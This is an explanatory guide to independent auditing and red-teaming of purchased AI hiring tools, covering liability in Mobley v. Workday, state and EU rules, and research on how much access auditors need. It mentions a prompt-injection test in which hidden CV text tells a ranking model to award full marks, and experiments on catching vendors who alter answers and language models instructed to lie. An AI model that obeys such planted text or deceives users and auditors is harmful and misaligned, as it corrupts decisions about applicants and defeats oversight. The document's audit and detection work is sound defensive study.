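# Independent audits and red-teaming of purchased AI products: why buyers want them and how assessors get access

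## Buyers, vendors and outside assessors

In an independent audit of a purchased AI product, a firm that belongs to neither the seller nor the buyer examines the product. Buyers commission these audits, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), because they are often responsible for what a product does but cannot see how it works. The outside firm cannot see this at first either, because the seller, or another company whose model the product uses, holds the documents, data and system access the firm needs.

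Most of the law and evidence concerns hiring. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, count more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources. They expect the same problems in healthcare, finance, education and criminal justice, where buyers also depend on software they cannot inspect.

### The chain behind one product

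Suppose an employer buys a product that ranks CVs. An applicant uploads a CV through the employer's careers page. The vendor's software extracts the text, adds instructions on how to score it against the job description, and sends everything to a large language model that another company trained and rents out. The model returns a score. The vendor's software sorts the applicants and removes those who score below the cut-off the employer chose, and a recruiter reads the remaining CVs.

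The company that trained the model is the developer. The company selling the product is the vendor. The employer is the deployer, or simply the buyer, and "employer" here can stand for any organisation that buys AI for its own work. Sharma and Molamohammadi tabulate what each party to AI hiring controls and what it cannot see. Fitted to the CV product, with the developer added, the table looks like this:

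| Party | Holds | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights, its training data, the results of its own tests | The job, the applicants, the employer's cut-off |
| Vendor | The scoring instructions, the sorting code, its own bias tests | The model's training data; how the product performs at each customer |
| Employer | The settings, the applicant records, the final hiring decisions | The vendor's code and instructions; the inside of the model |
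| Applicant | The CV and the outcome | The score, the criteria, sometimes the fact that software was involved |

Companies along this chain share information poorly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason, and adds that a company may not know it has created a risk. The scoring instructions are an example. Language-model products usually have a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add its own, and the deployer is often unaware of the others. The employer in the example may therefore be ranking people under two sets of instructions, the developer's and the vendor's, without having read either.

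Some faults also belong to no single party. Suppose the text extraction garbles CVs from one group more often, so that its members reach the ranking stage at 88 per cent of the other group's rate. The ranking then selects the remaining members at 88 per cent of the other group's rate. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's counts as adverse impact, so each stage passes when tested alone. The combined rate is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77 per cent of the other group's, so the system as a whole fails. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that such faults are as awkward to repair as to detect, because the vendor cannot change the employer's settings and the employer cannot change the vendor's model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how, as a result, each company takes responsibility for its own component and may ignore harm elsewhere.

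### Who answers for harm

Under American discrimination law, liability starts with the employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a human-resources vendor, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening software and was rejected each time. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions", such as hiring, to a third party. She also let the claim against Workday go forward, on the theory that a vendor whose tools reject candidates can be the employer's agent.

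Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the court would not treat the spreadsheet's maker as the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in the decision. A vendor whose tool scores people and recommends who advances could be treated as one. On that reasoning, the employer in the CV example is responsible for the cut-off and any criteria it typed in, and the vendor may have to answer for the ranking. These rulings are early, and the court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In a November 2026 filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company maintains that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

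Statutes written for AI split the duties differently. New York City's Local Law 144 puts all of them on the employer. The EU AI Act, as Sharma and Molamohammadi summarise it, requires the maker of a recruitment tool to use representative data and undergo a conformity assessment, and requires the deployer to arrange human oversight and monitor outcomes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a downstream company, such as a buyer, that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act and takes on a provider's obligations.

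The Workday case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence about a vendor's product. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports a ruling of 29 May 2026 that denied the applicants both Workday's bias-testing data and its customers' applicant data. The court held that the testing data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the tests to give legal advice. It also found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the customers' data on demand; the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that Workday's standard contract gives the customer ownership. Some of the third parties that the applicants had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Since even litigants with subpoenas had this much trouble, an employer with an ordinary software subscription cannot count on getting the vendor's test results when it needs them.

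### Kinds of assessment, and who pays for them

People in this field use terms loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term for auditing, evaluation and verification by outsiders. Buyers need finer distinctions because the assessments on offer are designed to answer different questions.

An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process that gives assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. For the CV product, the criterion might be the four-fifths rule. Evaluation is a broader term for any measurement of a system's properties, with or without a pass mark. For example, running 5,000 CVs through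 the product and plotting the scores is an evaluation. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) also prefers to call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an "audit".

Red-teaming has no checklist. It most resembles penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a company's network to find ways in, often by combining several small weaknesses. A red team working on the CV product might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to award full marks. If the trick works, the employer learns that the failure is possible, but not how many applicants are already using it. Red-team reports are a poor source for that sort of number.

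Certification attaches a recognisable mark to a finding. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Certification suits electrical goods because the appliance in the shop matches the one tested in the laboratory. But a vendor can change a CV ranker overnight, and Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks. Consultancy is advice to a client. Even when it is excellent, nobody outside the client has grounds to rely on it, and a firm that helped to design a product's fairness controls is poorly suited to audit them afterwards.

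Assessments also differ by whose interest they serve. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. A second-party assessment is done for a customer, by the customer's staff or an outside firm. A third-party assessment is independent of both sides. The standard warning about first-party assessment comes from aviation. Brundage and colleagues recount that by the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, and that 39 per cent of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

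These categories are less clear when the vendor pays for the audit. The firm it hires is an outside assessor, and the vendor will call its report independent, but the vendor chooses the firm and can choose another next year. Brundage and colleagues find that model developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, and a product vendor paying for an audit has similar leverage. In exchange, the assessor gets to examine the code and scoring instructions and question the engineers. It will probably not see any particular employer's applicant data, which in Workday's case is held in separate, password-protected customer accounts.

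An assessor hired by the employer, by contrast, can study the real applicant records and cut-off, so it can answer the question the employer will face in court. But it may see no more of the product than an ordinary user does unless the contract provides for more access. An employer that has used a tool for two years also has its own reasons to hope for a clean report.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides an assessor's access into four kinds, and later writers have largely adopted its terms.

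With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and see outputs. For the CV product, the assessor can submit two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most commonly the probability the model gave to each possible answer. The assessor can then see, for example, whether a CV labelled "good" was almost as likely to be labelled "fair".

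White-box access lets an assessor inspect the model's weights (the numerical values that training produced), observe its internal activity as it reads a CV, and train it further. An assessor could look for internal activity that tracks an applicant's age, then suppress it and see whether the score changes. Outside-the-box access covers sources of information other than the model itself, such as documentation, training details, logs, code and conversations with staff. In the CV example, the assessor should first ask for the text of the vendor's scoring instructions.

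Among the first three kinds of access, each broader kind includes the narrower ones. Outside-the-box access is separate. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, an assessor with only outside-the-box access cannot run test queries, and an assessor with full white-box access still cannot examine the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, which documents alone cannot provide.

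Papers differ on what these labels cover. Casper and colleagues classify training data as outside-the-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include it in white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code as white-box, but Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box. A contract that promises "white-box access" without listing the items included therefore leaves a lot open to later dispute.

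The point of access also affects what an assessor can test. An assessor using the employer's own account tests the whole product, with the vendor's instructions and the employer's settings in place. One using the interface that the developer sells to programmers tests only the underlying model, which no applicant encounters in that form. If the developer keeps the model's weights private, a vendor that rents the model cannot give assessors white-box access to it. Diakopoulos makes the general point that auditing a whole system may require access from several companies.

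### How the trade grew

Uninvited outsiders carried out the earliest audits. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* traces these audits back to SABRE, an airline reservation system whose displays favored its creator, American Airlines, over rivals. University researchers have since examined targeted advertising, online prices and search engines. In about 2020, vendors of hiring tools began to commission audits of their own products. New York City's Local Law 144, the first American law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools, took effect in July 2023. Language models then created a market for red-teaming, and by January 2024 developers were giving outside testers black-box access to their newest systems and OpenAI was running a standing Red-Teaming Network. In 2026 attention turned to auditing the frontier developers themselves, the companies whose general-purpose models are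 at or near the state of the art. By September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* was tracking state and federal legislation, executive action and industry plans for outside assessment.

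## Deciding whether to commission an outside assessment

An outside assessment is worth paying for if the result could change what the buyer does with the product, or if the buyer may later have to prove to someone else, such as a judge or an insurer, that it checked the product.

### What an assessment does for a buyer in court

An employer can break American discrimination law without meaning to. Under the theory of disparate impact, applicants need only show that a hiring practice screens out a protected group at a markedly higher rate, and the employer must then justify the practice. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that even a tool adopted to increase diversity can create liability this way. Employers therefore have to count outcomes. CDF advises them to do this periodically and keep the data, because a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may infer adverse impact from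 a gap in the records.

In a negligence claim, by contrast, the claimant argues that the buyer failed to take reasonable care, as when a hospital puts a triage tool into use without trying it on its own patients. The claim depends on what the buyer did beforehand, so a competent assessment helps the buyer's defense even if it missed the fault. An assessment helps less against a disparate-impact claim, because commissioning one does not remove a disparity shown in the employer's own records.

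An assessment can also hurt the buyer that commissions it, because an unfavourable report is evidence that the buyer knew about the problem. In the Workday case the court let the vendor withhold its bias tests as privileged, and Maatman and colleagues, of the law firm Duane Morris, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their own tests to gain the same protection. That protection has conditions, and Workday told the court that the tests had no business purpose and that it had not given the data to any regulator. An employer that wants to show its report to an insurer or to worried applicants will struggle to keep the same report secret in court, so it should decide whether to share the report or keep it privileged before it hires anyone.

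### Mobley v. Workday at the end of 2026

Derek Mobley sued Workday, the vendor, but not the employers that had rejected him, so the rulings so far mostly concern whether a vendor can be liable at all. His complaint argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of the employers. Judge Lin let the agent theory proceed because the discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

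Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, but the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin observed that without agent liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

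In June 2026 Lin widened Workday's exposure under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor in Workday's position is directly liable for its own conduct under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, whether or not its customers are also liable. Applicants in other states can rely on the Act because they allege that Workday runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. In July the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling that permits age-based disparate-impact claims.

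More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which the court preliminarily certified as a collective action in May 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that collective and to deny class status to the wider claims over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI features ever scored them. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

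Employers that use Workday have reason to check their own screening whichever side Lin accepts. In its defence, Workday argues that each customer switches the features on and configures them, and that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. If Lin accepts this, attention will shift to the employers' settings and staff. If she accepts the applicants' account, Workday may be liable as an agent, but the employers will remain answerable for what they delegated.

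Before an employer pays anybody to test its AI features, it should check whether they are switched on, which costs little. Among the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations in the same filings, 112 had enabled one of the three disputed features and nearly 500 had not.

Federal agencies are now a smaller part of the risk. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, repeats a lawyer's statement from an older article that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) "has made very clear" that employers will be liable for vendors' mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC's guidance on assessing adverse impact from AI selection tools has since been deleted, and that an April 2025 executive order told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in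 civil-rights enforcement. The order does not bind private claimants, as Mobley's case shows.

### What deployers must do

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit, while the other main employment laws require notices, records and human oversight. The Colorado row comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares with California's new privacy rules. The other rows come from California's civil-rights regulations, Illinois's House Bill 3773 and the EU AI Act.

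| Law | Status | Main duties of an employer that uses a hiring tool | Must the employer hire an outside auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California civil-rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory automated decisions; keep the related records for four years | No, but testing counts as evidence |
| California privacy rules | From 1 January 2027, for businesses above certain size thresholds | Give notice before use; explain decisions on request; offer an opt-out or a human appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools | No |
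| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Give notice before use; explain a rejection within 30 days; offer correction of data and human review; keep records for three years | No |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect; tell applicants and employees about its use | No |
| EU AI Act | Original start date August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | Follow the maker's instructions; assign human oversight; monitor the tool; keep logs; inform candidates | No |

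A European buyer should confirm which start date applies before it treats the Act as a reason to commission anything now.

Colorado nearly went further. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies using high-risk systems to take reasonable care and complete annual impact assessments. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the start date slipped from February to June 2026, and the governor signed a replacement in May, before the original took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the duty of care and the annual assessments among the provisions removed, and Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) adds the bias-audit requirements. Anyone selling audits can no longer cite the original Act as a legal reason to buy one.

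Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by xAI, an AI developer, could delay the replacement as well. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that such a statement does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

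Even so, the new statute gives an employer reasons to understand its tool. In discrimination cases under state law, courts must divide fault between the employer and the vendor (the statute's "deployer" and "developer") according to each one's share. An assessment that separates the effect of the employer's cut-off from the effect of the vendor's ranking is evidence of those shares. The statute voids contract terms that would make one side pay for the other's discriminatory acts, so an employer cannot rely on the vendor's indemnity to cover its own mistakes. Following the statute's procedures is no defence to a discrimination claim. The statute also requires the person who reviews a rejection to understand the main factors behind the score and not simply defer to it. A recruiter who knows only that an applicant scored 58 cannot do that review.

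California's privacy rules create a different incentive, but only where software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. A CV ranker that removes low scorers before a recruiter reads anything would make such a decision about the people it removes. The business must then offer them an opt-out or a human appeal, unless the tool serves solely to assess ability to do the job and "works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating", in Zweifel-Keegan's summary. An employer relying on this exception needs evidence on both points, which an outside assessment can provide.

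Under the state's civil-rights regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. The quality and recency of the testing also matter, as does what the employer did about the results. An old report that nobody acted on could therefore count against the employer.

### Insurance, procurement, security and performance

Insurance can cover liabilities that an indemnity cannot. Colorado's statute, for example, expressly lets companies insure against the liabilities it bars them from shifting by contract. An insurer asked to cover hiring decisions may want to know which tool the employer uses, who has tested it and whether a person reviews rejections. An assessment helps if it lowers the premium or gets the employer cover it would otherwise lack. Before commissioning one for this reason, the employer should ask its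 broker to confirm in writing whether it would do either.

Insurers can also exclude AI from a policy instead of asking questions about it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers are cautious partly because a single fault can cause losses at many policyholders at once. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and court filings cited by Sellers report that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through it. An insurer that might face claims from hundreds of those organisations together may prefer an exclusion to an audit. Employers therefore have reason to check whether their employment-practices policy, the kind that normally covers discrimination claims, covers the tool.

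Procurement rules create demand for outside assessments more directly. A public body can require a test report in its tender, and a large company can forbid its managers to sign a contract without one. The vendor then has a reason to pay for one report and show it to every customer. This costs less overall than a separate assessment for each customer, but the report will describe the vendor's standard configuration, and a buyer may use the product differently.

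Security can justify red-teaming even where fairness is not in question. A CV ranker reads files from strangers and stores personal data about everyone who applies. If it can also send emails or open the employer's other systems, a malicious CV might do more than raise the applicant's score. Whether a red team is good value depends on what the worst successful attack could reach. It is probably poor value if the attack could only inflate one score and a recruiter would notice, but probably good value if the attack could reach the payroll system.

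A buyer may also doubt whether the product works. If the vendor promises that the ranker finds the best 20 per cent of applicants, a general test elsewhere cannot establish whether it does so for this employer's jobs and applicants. The employer can check this claim more easily than any other without outside help, because it already has past applicants and recruiters who can judge them.

### Whether customers and insurers will drive auditing

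In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, argued that customers and insurers could make auditing spread without a legal requirement. Businesses that depend on AI models would want assurance that the models work as promised, and insurers could make an audit a condition of cover. Brundage was talking mainly about developers of frontier models, but customers and insurers could in principle put the same pressure on the vendor of a CV ranker.

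Employers have a reason to commission outside assessments because they answer for tools they cannot see into, and the Workday litigation has made that responsibility expensive to ignore. Evidence that they pay for such assessments is much harder to find. Trade-press surveys mostly measure how many employers use AI. Sellers reports a survey by MyPerfectResume, a CV-writing service, in which 73 per cent of employers said they use AI in hiring decisions, and half said their tools automatically reject up to 50 per cent of applications before any human review. "Up to 50 per cent" includes employers whose tools reject almost nobody, and neither figure shows whether anyone had the tools tested or who paid. Colorado's businesses welcomed a law that does not require audits, which suggests that heavy use of AI does not naturally lead to auditing.

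Law firms' advice to test is also weak evidence of demand. CDF Labor Law recommends regular testing, and Duane Morris recommends testing under lawyers' supervision, but both firms sell the legal services that such testing requires. Their advice may well be sound, but it doesn't show that employers are buying tests. Even in New York City, where the law requires an audit, few employers have published one.

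Unequal bargaining power is another problem for Brundage's argument. A bank that spends tens of millions on a model can insist on an audit before it signs, but an employer that is one of 11,500 customers mostly accepts the standard contract. Small buyers could still exert pressure together through a trade association or a shared tender, and an insurer could do it for them by asking every client the same question about audits.

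The evidence on insurers is mixed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, ties its cover to audits against a standard it wrote itself. This is the mechanism Brundage describes, but the company has a commercial interest in that standard. Verisk's exclusions are evidence against the argument, because an insurer that excludes a risk has no need to learn how big it is. For the argument to hold for ordinary hiring tools, mainstream insurers would have to offer better terms to employers with an audit than to those without, and keep doing so when a competitor asks fewer questions. An employer deciding today should base the decision on its own reasons, without counting on an insurance discount.

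### When to keep the money

Some products do not merit an assessment. If software drafts job advertisements and a manager rewrites them before publication, a bad draft wastes a few minutes. The employer should still check how people use a tool, because it can come to influence more important decisions without anyone planning it. For example, recruiters who first sort applicants by score for convenience may eventually stop opening applications in the bottom half of the list.

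A good report may already exist, and it can substitute for a new one if it covers the same version and feature, with applicants and settings close enough to the buyer's. Workday says that its three disputed features came from two companies and were trained on different data, so a report on one would reveal little about the others. Sellers also mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants. A vendor-wide average therefore gives a particular employer little reassurance.

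The buyer's own trial is often a better choice than an outside assessment. It uses the buyer's own applicants and jobs, and it can start as soon as the vendor provides a test account. But it shows what happened without showing why. Outsiders also give the results little weight because they know the buyer may have wanted the product to pass.

The last reason not to commission an assessment is limited access. Suppose an employer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a product has a serious hidden fault, which would cost $500,000. An assessor with good access would find it 80 per cent of the time. The assessment is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $40,000, provided that the employer would act on the finding. With only an ordinary user account, the assessor might find the fault half the time, which lowers the value to $25,000. At a fee of $30,000, only the first assessment is worth buying.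 These numbers are invented, and a real employer's would be guesses, but the calculation is still useful because the employer has to consider how likely the assessor is to find anything with the access on offer. Even a thorough assessment has no value if no possible finding would change the employer's decision.

### The CV ranker as a decision

Suppose the employer considering a CV ranker hires customer-service staff. It first tests the ranker on last year's applicants, 1,000 men and 600 women who stated their sex on the form. At the vendor's suggested cut-off of 70 points, 400 men (40 per cent) and 180 women (30 per cent) go through. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths line.

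The employer tries a cut-off of 60. Now 600 men (60 per cent) and 312 women (52 per cent) go through, and the ratio rises to 0.87. Recruiters will have to read 912 CVs instead of 580. To test the ranking, two recruiters judge 200 of the CVs without seeing the scores and choose 50 people to interview. The cut-off of 60 drops 4 of those 50, compared with 15 at the cut-off of 70.

Given these results, the employer can buy the product, set the cut-off at 60, and check the ratio again after the first few hundred real applicants. The ratio is a rule of thumb and does not protect the employer from a claim, but finding the better setting did not require an outside firm.

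Suppose instead that women had done worse at every workable cut-off. The employer could not fix this by changing its own settings, and it would need to know what in the ranking caused the gap. The vendor's scoring instructions might deduct points for breaks in employment, which would penalise people who had taken parental leave. An outside assessment could then change the decision, if the vendor lets the assessor read the instructions and rerun the CVs without the deduction.

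| What the employer learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| The ratio stays above 0.80 and few good applicants fall below the cut-off | Buys, and keeps monitoring |
| A different cut-off fixes the disparity at an acceptable cost in reading time | Buys with the changed setting |
| An assessor traces the disparity to the vendor's instructions, and the vendor corrects them | Repeats the trial, then buys if the ratio holds |
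| The assessor finds the cause and the vendor will not correct it | Refuses |
| The disparity persists and the vendor will not give an assessor access | Refuses without paying for an assessment |
| The ranking drops many of the people whom recruiters would interview | Refuses, even if the ratio is good |

The employer should write its own version of this table before the trial starts, with numbers in place of "few" and "many". Otherwise, a manager who has seen a good demonstration and promised the team less reading may decide that a ratio of 0.78 is close enough.

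## Matching the access requested to the question asked

An assessor rarely needs everything a vendor could provide, and a request for everything is more likely to be refused. The buyer should first decide what question it wants answered, then ask for the least access needed to answer it. An employer that wants to know whether its CV ranker passes men and women at the same rate may need only its own records. If it suspects that the vendor shows assessors different scores from the ones real applicants get, the assessor will need more access to the product.

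| Buyer's question | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select groups at unequal rates? | The employer's records of scores, outcomes and groups, with black-box queries if the records are too few | Why the rates differ |
| Does the product leak personal data? | Black-box queries | Leaks that the queries missed; what the vendor stores |
| Is anyone concealing or altering the product's answers? | The raw scores behind the answers, and usually some of the model's internal activity | Kinds of concealment the assessor has not studied |
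| Does the product suit this workplace? | Black-box queries through the employer's own account, and a view of how staff use the results | Performance after an update or in other jobs |

Records of real applicants are usually the best evidence of selection rates. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains, New York City's rules for bias audits allow auditors to use test data, such as invented CVs, only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant result. The rules also forbid auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, so an employer with thousands of records but no demographic data may still need test data.

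Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that outsiders can extract a model's training data through ordinary query access. One leaked phone number is enough to prove a leak, but a thousand clean replies cannot rule one out, because a finite number of queries cannot by itself guarantee how a black box will behave. To tell the employer how long the vendor keeps applicants' CVs, the assessor needs documents and logs, because queries cannot reveal it.

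Whether the product suits a workplace depends on the employer's jobs, settings and recruiters, so the assessor should test it through the employer's own account and watch how recruiters use the scores. Access to the model's weights would add little to this assessment.

Assessors need the deepest access to test for concealed or altered answers. Most of the evidence on how deep that access must be comes from experiments that Goyal and colleagues published in November 2026.

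### Measuring access against data and computing power

Vendors and assessors usually argue only about access. Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford also asked how much data and computing power an auditor needs, and whether more of one resource can make up for less of another.

They chose audit tasks for which they already knew the right answers. For each task they built an artificial auditor: a small neural network that receives the kind of evidence a human auditor would collect and returns a verdict. They trained it on examples with the answers attached, then scored it on examples it had not encountered. They repeated this with different amounts of three resources:

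- **Access:** how far into the model the auditor could see.
- **Data:** how many queries, or recorded conversations, the auditor had to work with.
- **Compute:** how many adjustable numbers the auditor's own network contained.

Each combination ran 64 times with different random choices.

The steps in access follow the structure of a neural network, which passes an input through successive layers of numbers. The final layer gives a raw score, and a cut-off turns that score into a prediction such as "advance" or "reject". At the lowest step, the auditor saw only the prediction. The next step added the raw score, and further steps added the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input.

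Goyal and colleagues plotted the results like a contour map, with each line joining combinations of access and query count that gave equally good audits. If a line runs from "little access, many queries" to "deep access, few queries", an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries. If the lines run parallel to the access axis, deeper access doesn't improve the audit.

They used two measures of quality. One is mean absolute error, the average size of an auditor's errors. If two models have true gaps of 10 and 20 percentage points between groups, and the auditor estimates 13 and 19, the errors are 3 points and 1 point, so the mean absolute error is 2 points, or 0.02.

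The other measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies when the auditor has to tell two kinds of answer apart. It is the probability that the auditor finds a randomly chosen altered answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.00. An auditor that scores 0.90 ranks such a pair wrongly one time in ten.

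### Unequal selection rates

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 randomly generated cases. Each case consisted of five numbers, one of which marked the person's group. The researchers adjusted the training so that some classifiers treated the two groups alike and others treated them very differently. The auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups, using 4 to 100 queries.

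More queries cut the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, and enlarging the network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

The compute finding matters less to a buyer than the data finding, because a human assessor can calculate the gap in a spreadsheet by subtracting one average from the other. The artificial auditor received the queries and a set of distances between them, and had to learn how these related to the gap.

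The employer's trial of the CV ranker shows why the number of applicants tested matters. At the vendor's suggested cut-off, the employer found a gap of 10 percentage points between men and women. If it had tested only 50 men and 50 women, the gap's standard error (its typical random error) would have been about 9 points, and the whole difference could easily have been chance. With the 1,000 men and 600 women it tested, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and with 5,000 of each it would be about 1 point. Seeing inside the model would hardly reduce this uncertainty, which depends mainly on how many applicants are tested.

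### Altered answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one case from the auditor and returns the model's response to a different one. A vendor could do the same by replacing an embarrassing score for one CV with the score for another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers to test this. To make the swaps hard to spot, they chose a similar case for which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

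An auditor that saw only predictions scored an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, even with 1,400 queries to each model. A "reject" looks the same whichever CV produced it. On average across the different amounts of data and compute, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, but the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details of the original case that later layers discard.

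Even with these gains, the average is only about 0.69. That average includes auditors limited to one query per model, which did little better than chance at any level of access. When auditors could see more than predictions, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

Careless cheating is much easier to catch. In a side test, Goyal and colleagues chose the most similar case with the opposite prediction as the substitute, without matching the confidence. These substitutes tended to fall close to the model's cut-off, and the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. Assessors who can't get access to internal activity should still ask for raw scores.

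A vendor willing to falsify scores might also falsify the internal readings. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, since the vendor would have to invent consistent readings across many layers. But they add that the auditor would need a capable detector and many samples to notice the fraud.

If an employer already uses the product, the assessor can check for one version of the problem more easily, by resubmitting past applicants' CVs and comparing the new scores with the ones on file. Small differences are normal because a language model's scores can vary between runs, but a large shift in the applicants' favour, with no update in between, would need an explanation. This check works only if the vendor treated the original applicants honestly.

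### Lies

The third task used four existing language models, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A false answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets the statement right when it isn't told to. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

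The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models, for the largest artificial auditor.

| What the auditor could see | With 100 transcripts | With 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

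More data can make up for much of the missing access here, but not all of it. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, just below the 0.92 of an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The 0.90 also required word probabilities, a form of grey-box access; with strictly black-box access, the score is 0.86.

Nearly all the benefit of seeing the model's internals came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which was the first one the auditor could see. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. An assessor who has access to that first layer therefore has little reason to delay a negotiation to get the others. Compute mattered even less. With 3,000 transcripts, an auditor 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

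Results also differed considerably between models. With 3,000 transcripts, a smaller auditor that read only the replies averaged 0.78 on the Mistral model and 0.91 on the Gemma model. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement calibrated on one model may be wrong for another, which is a problem for a buyer whose vendor can switch models during the contract.

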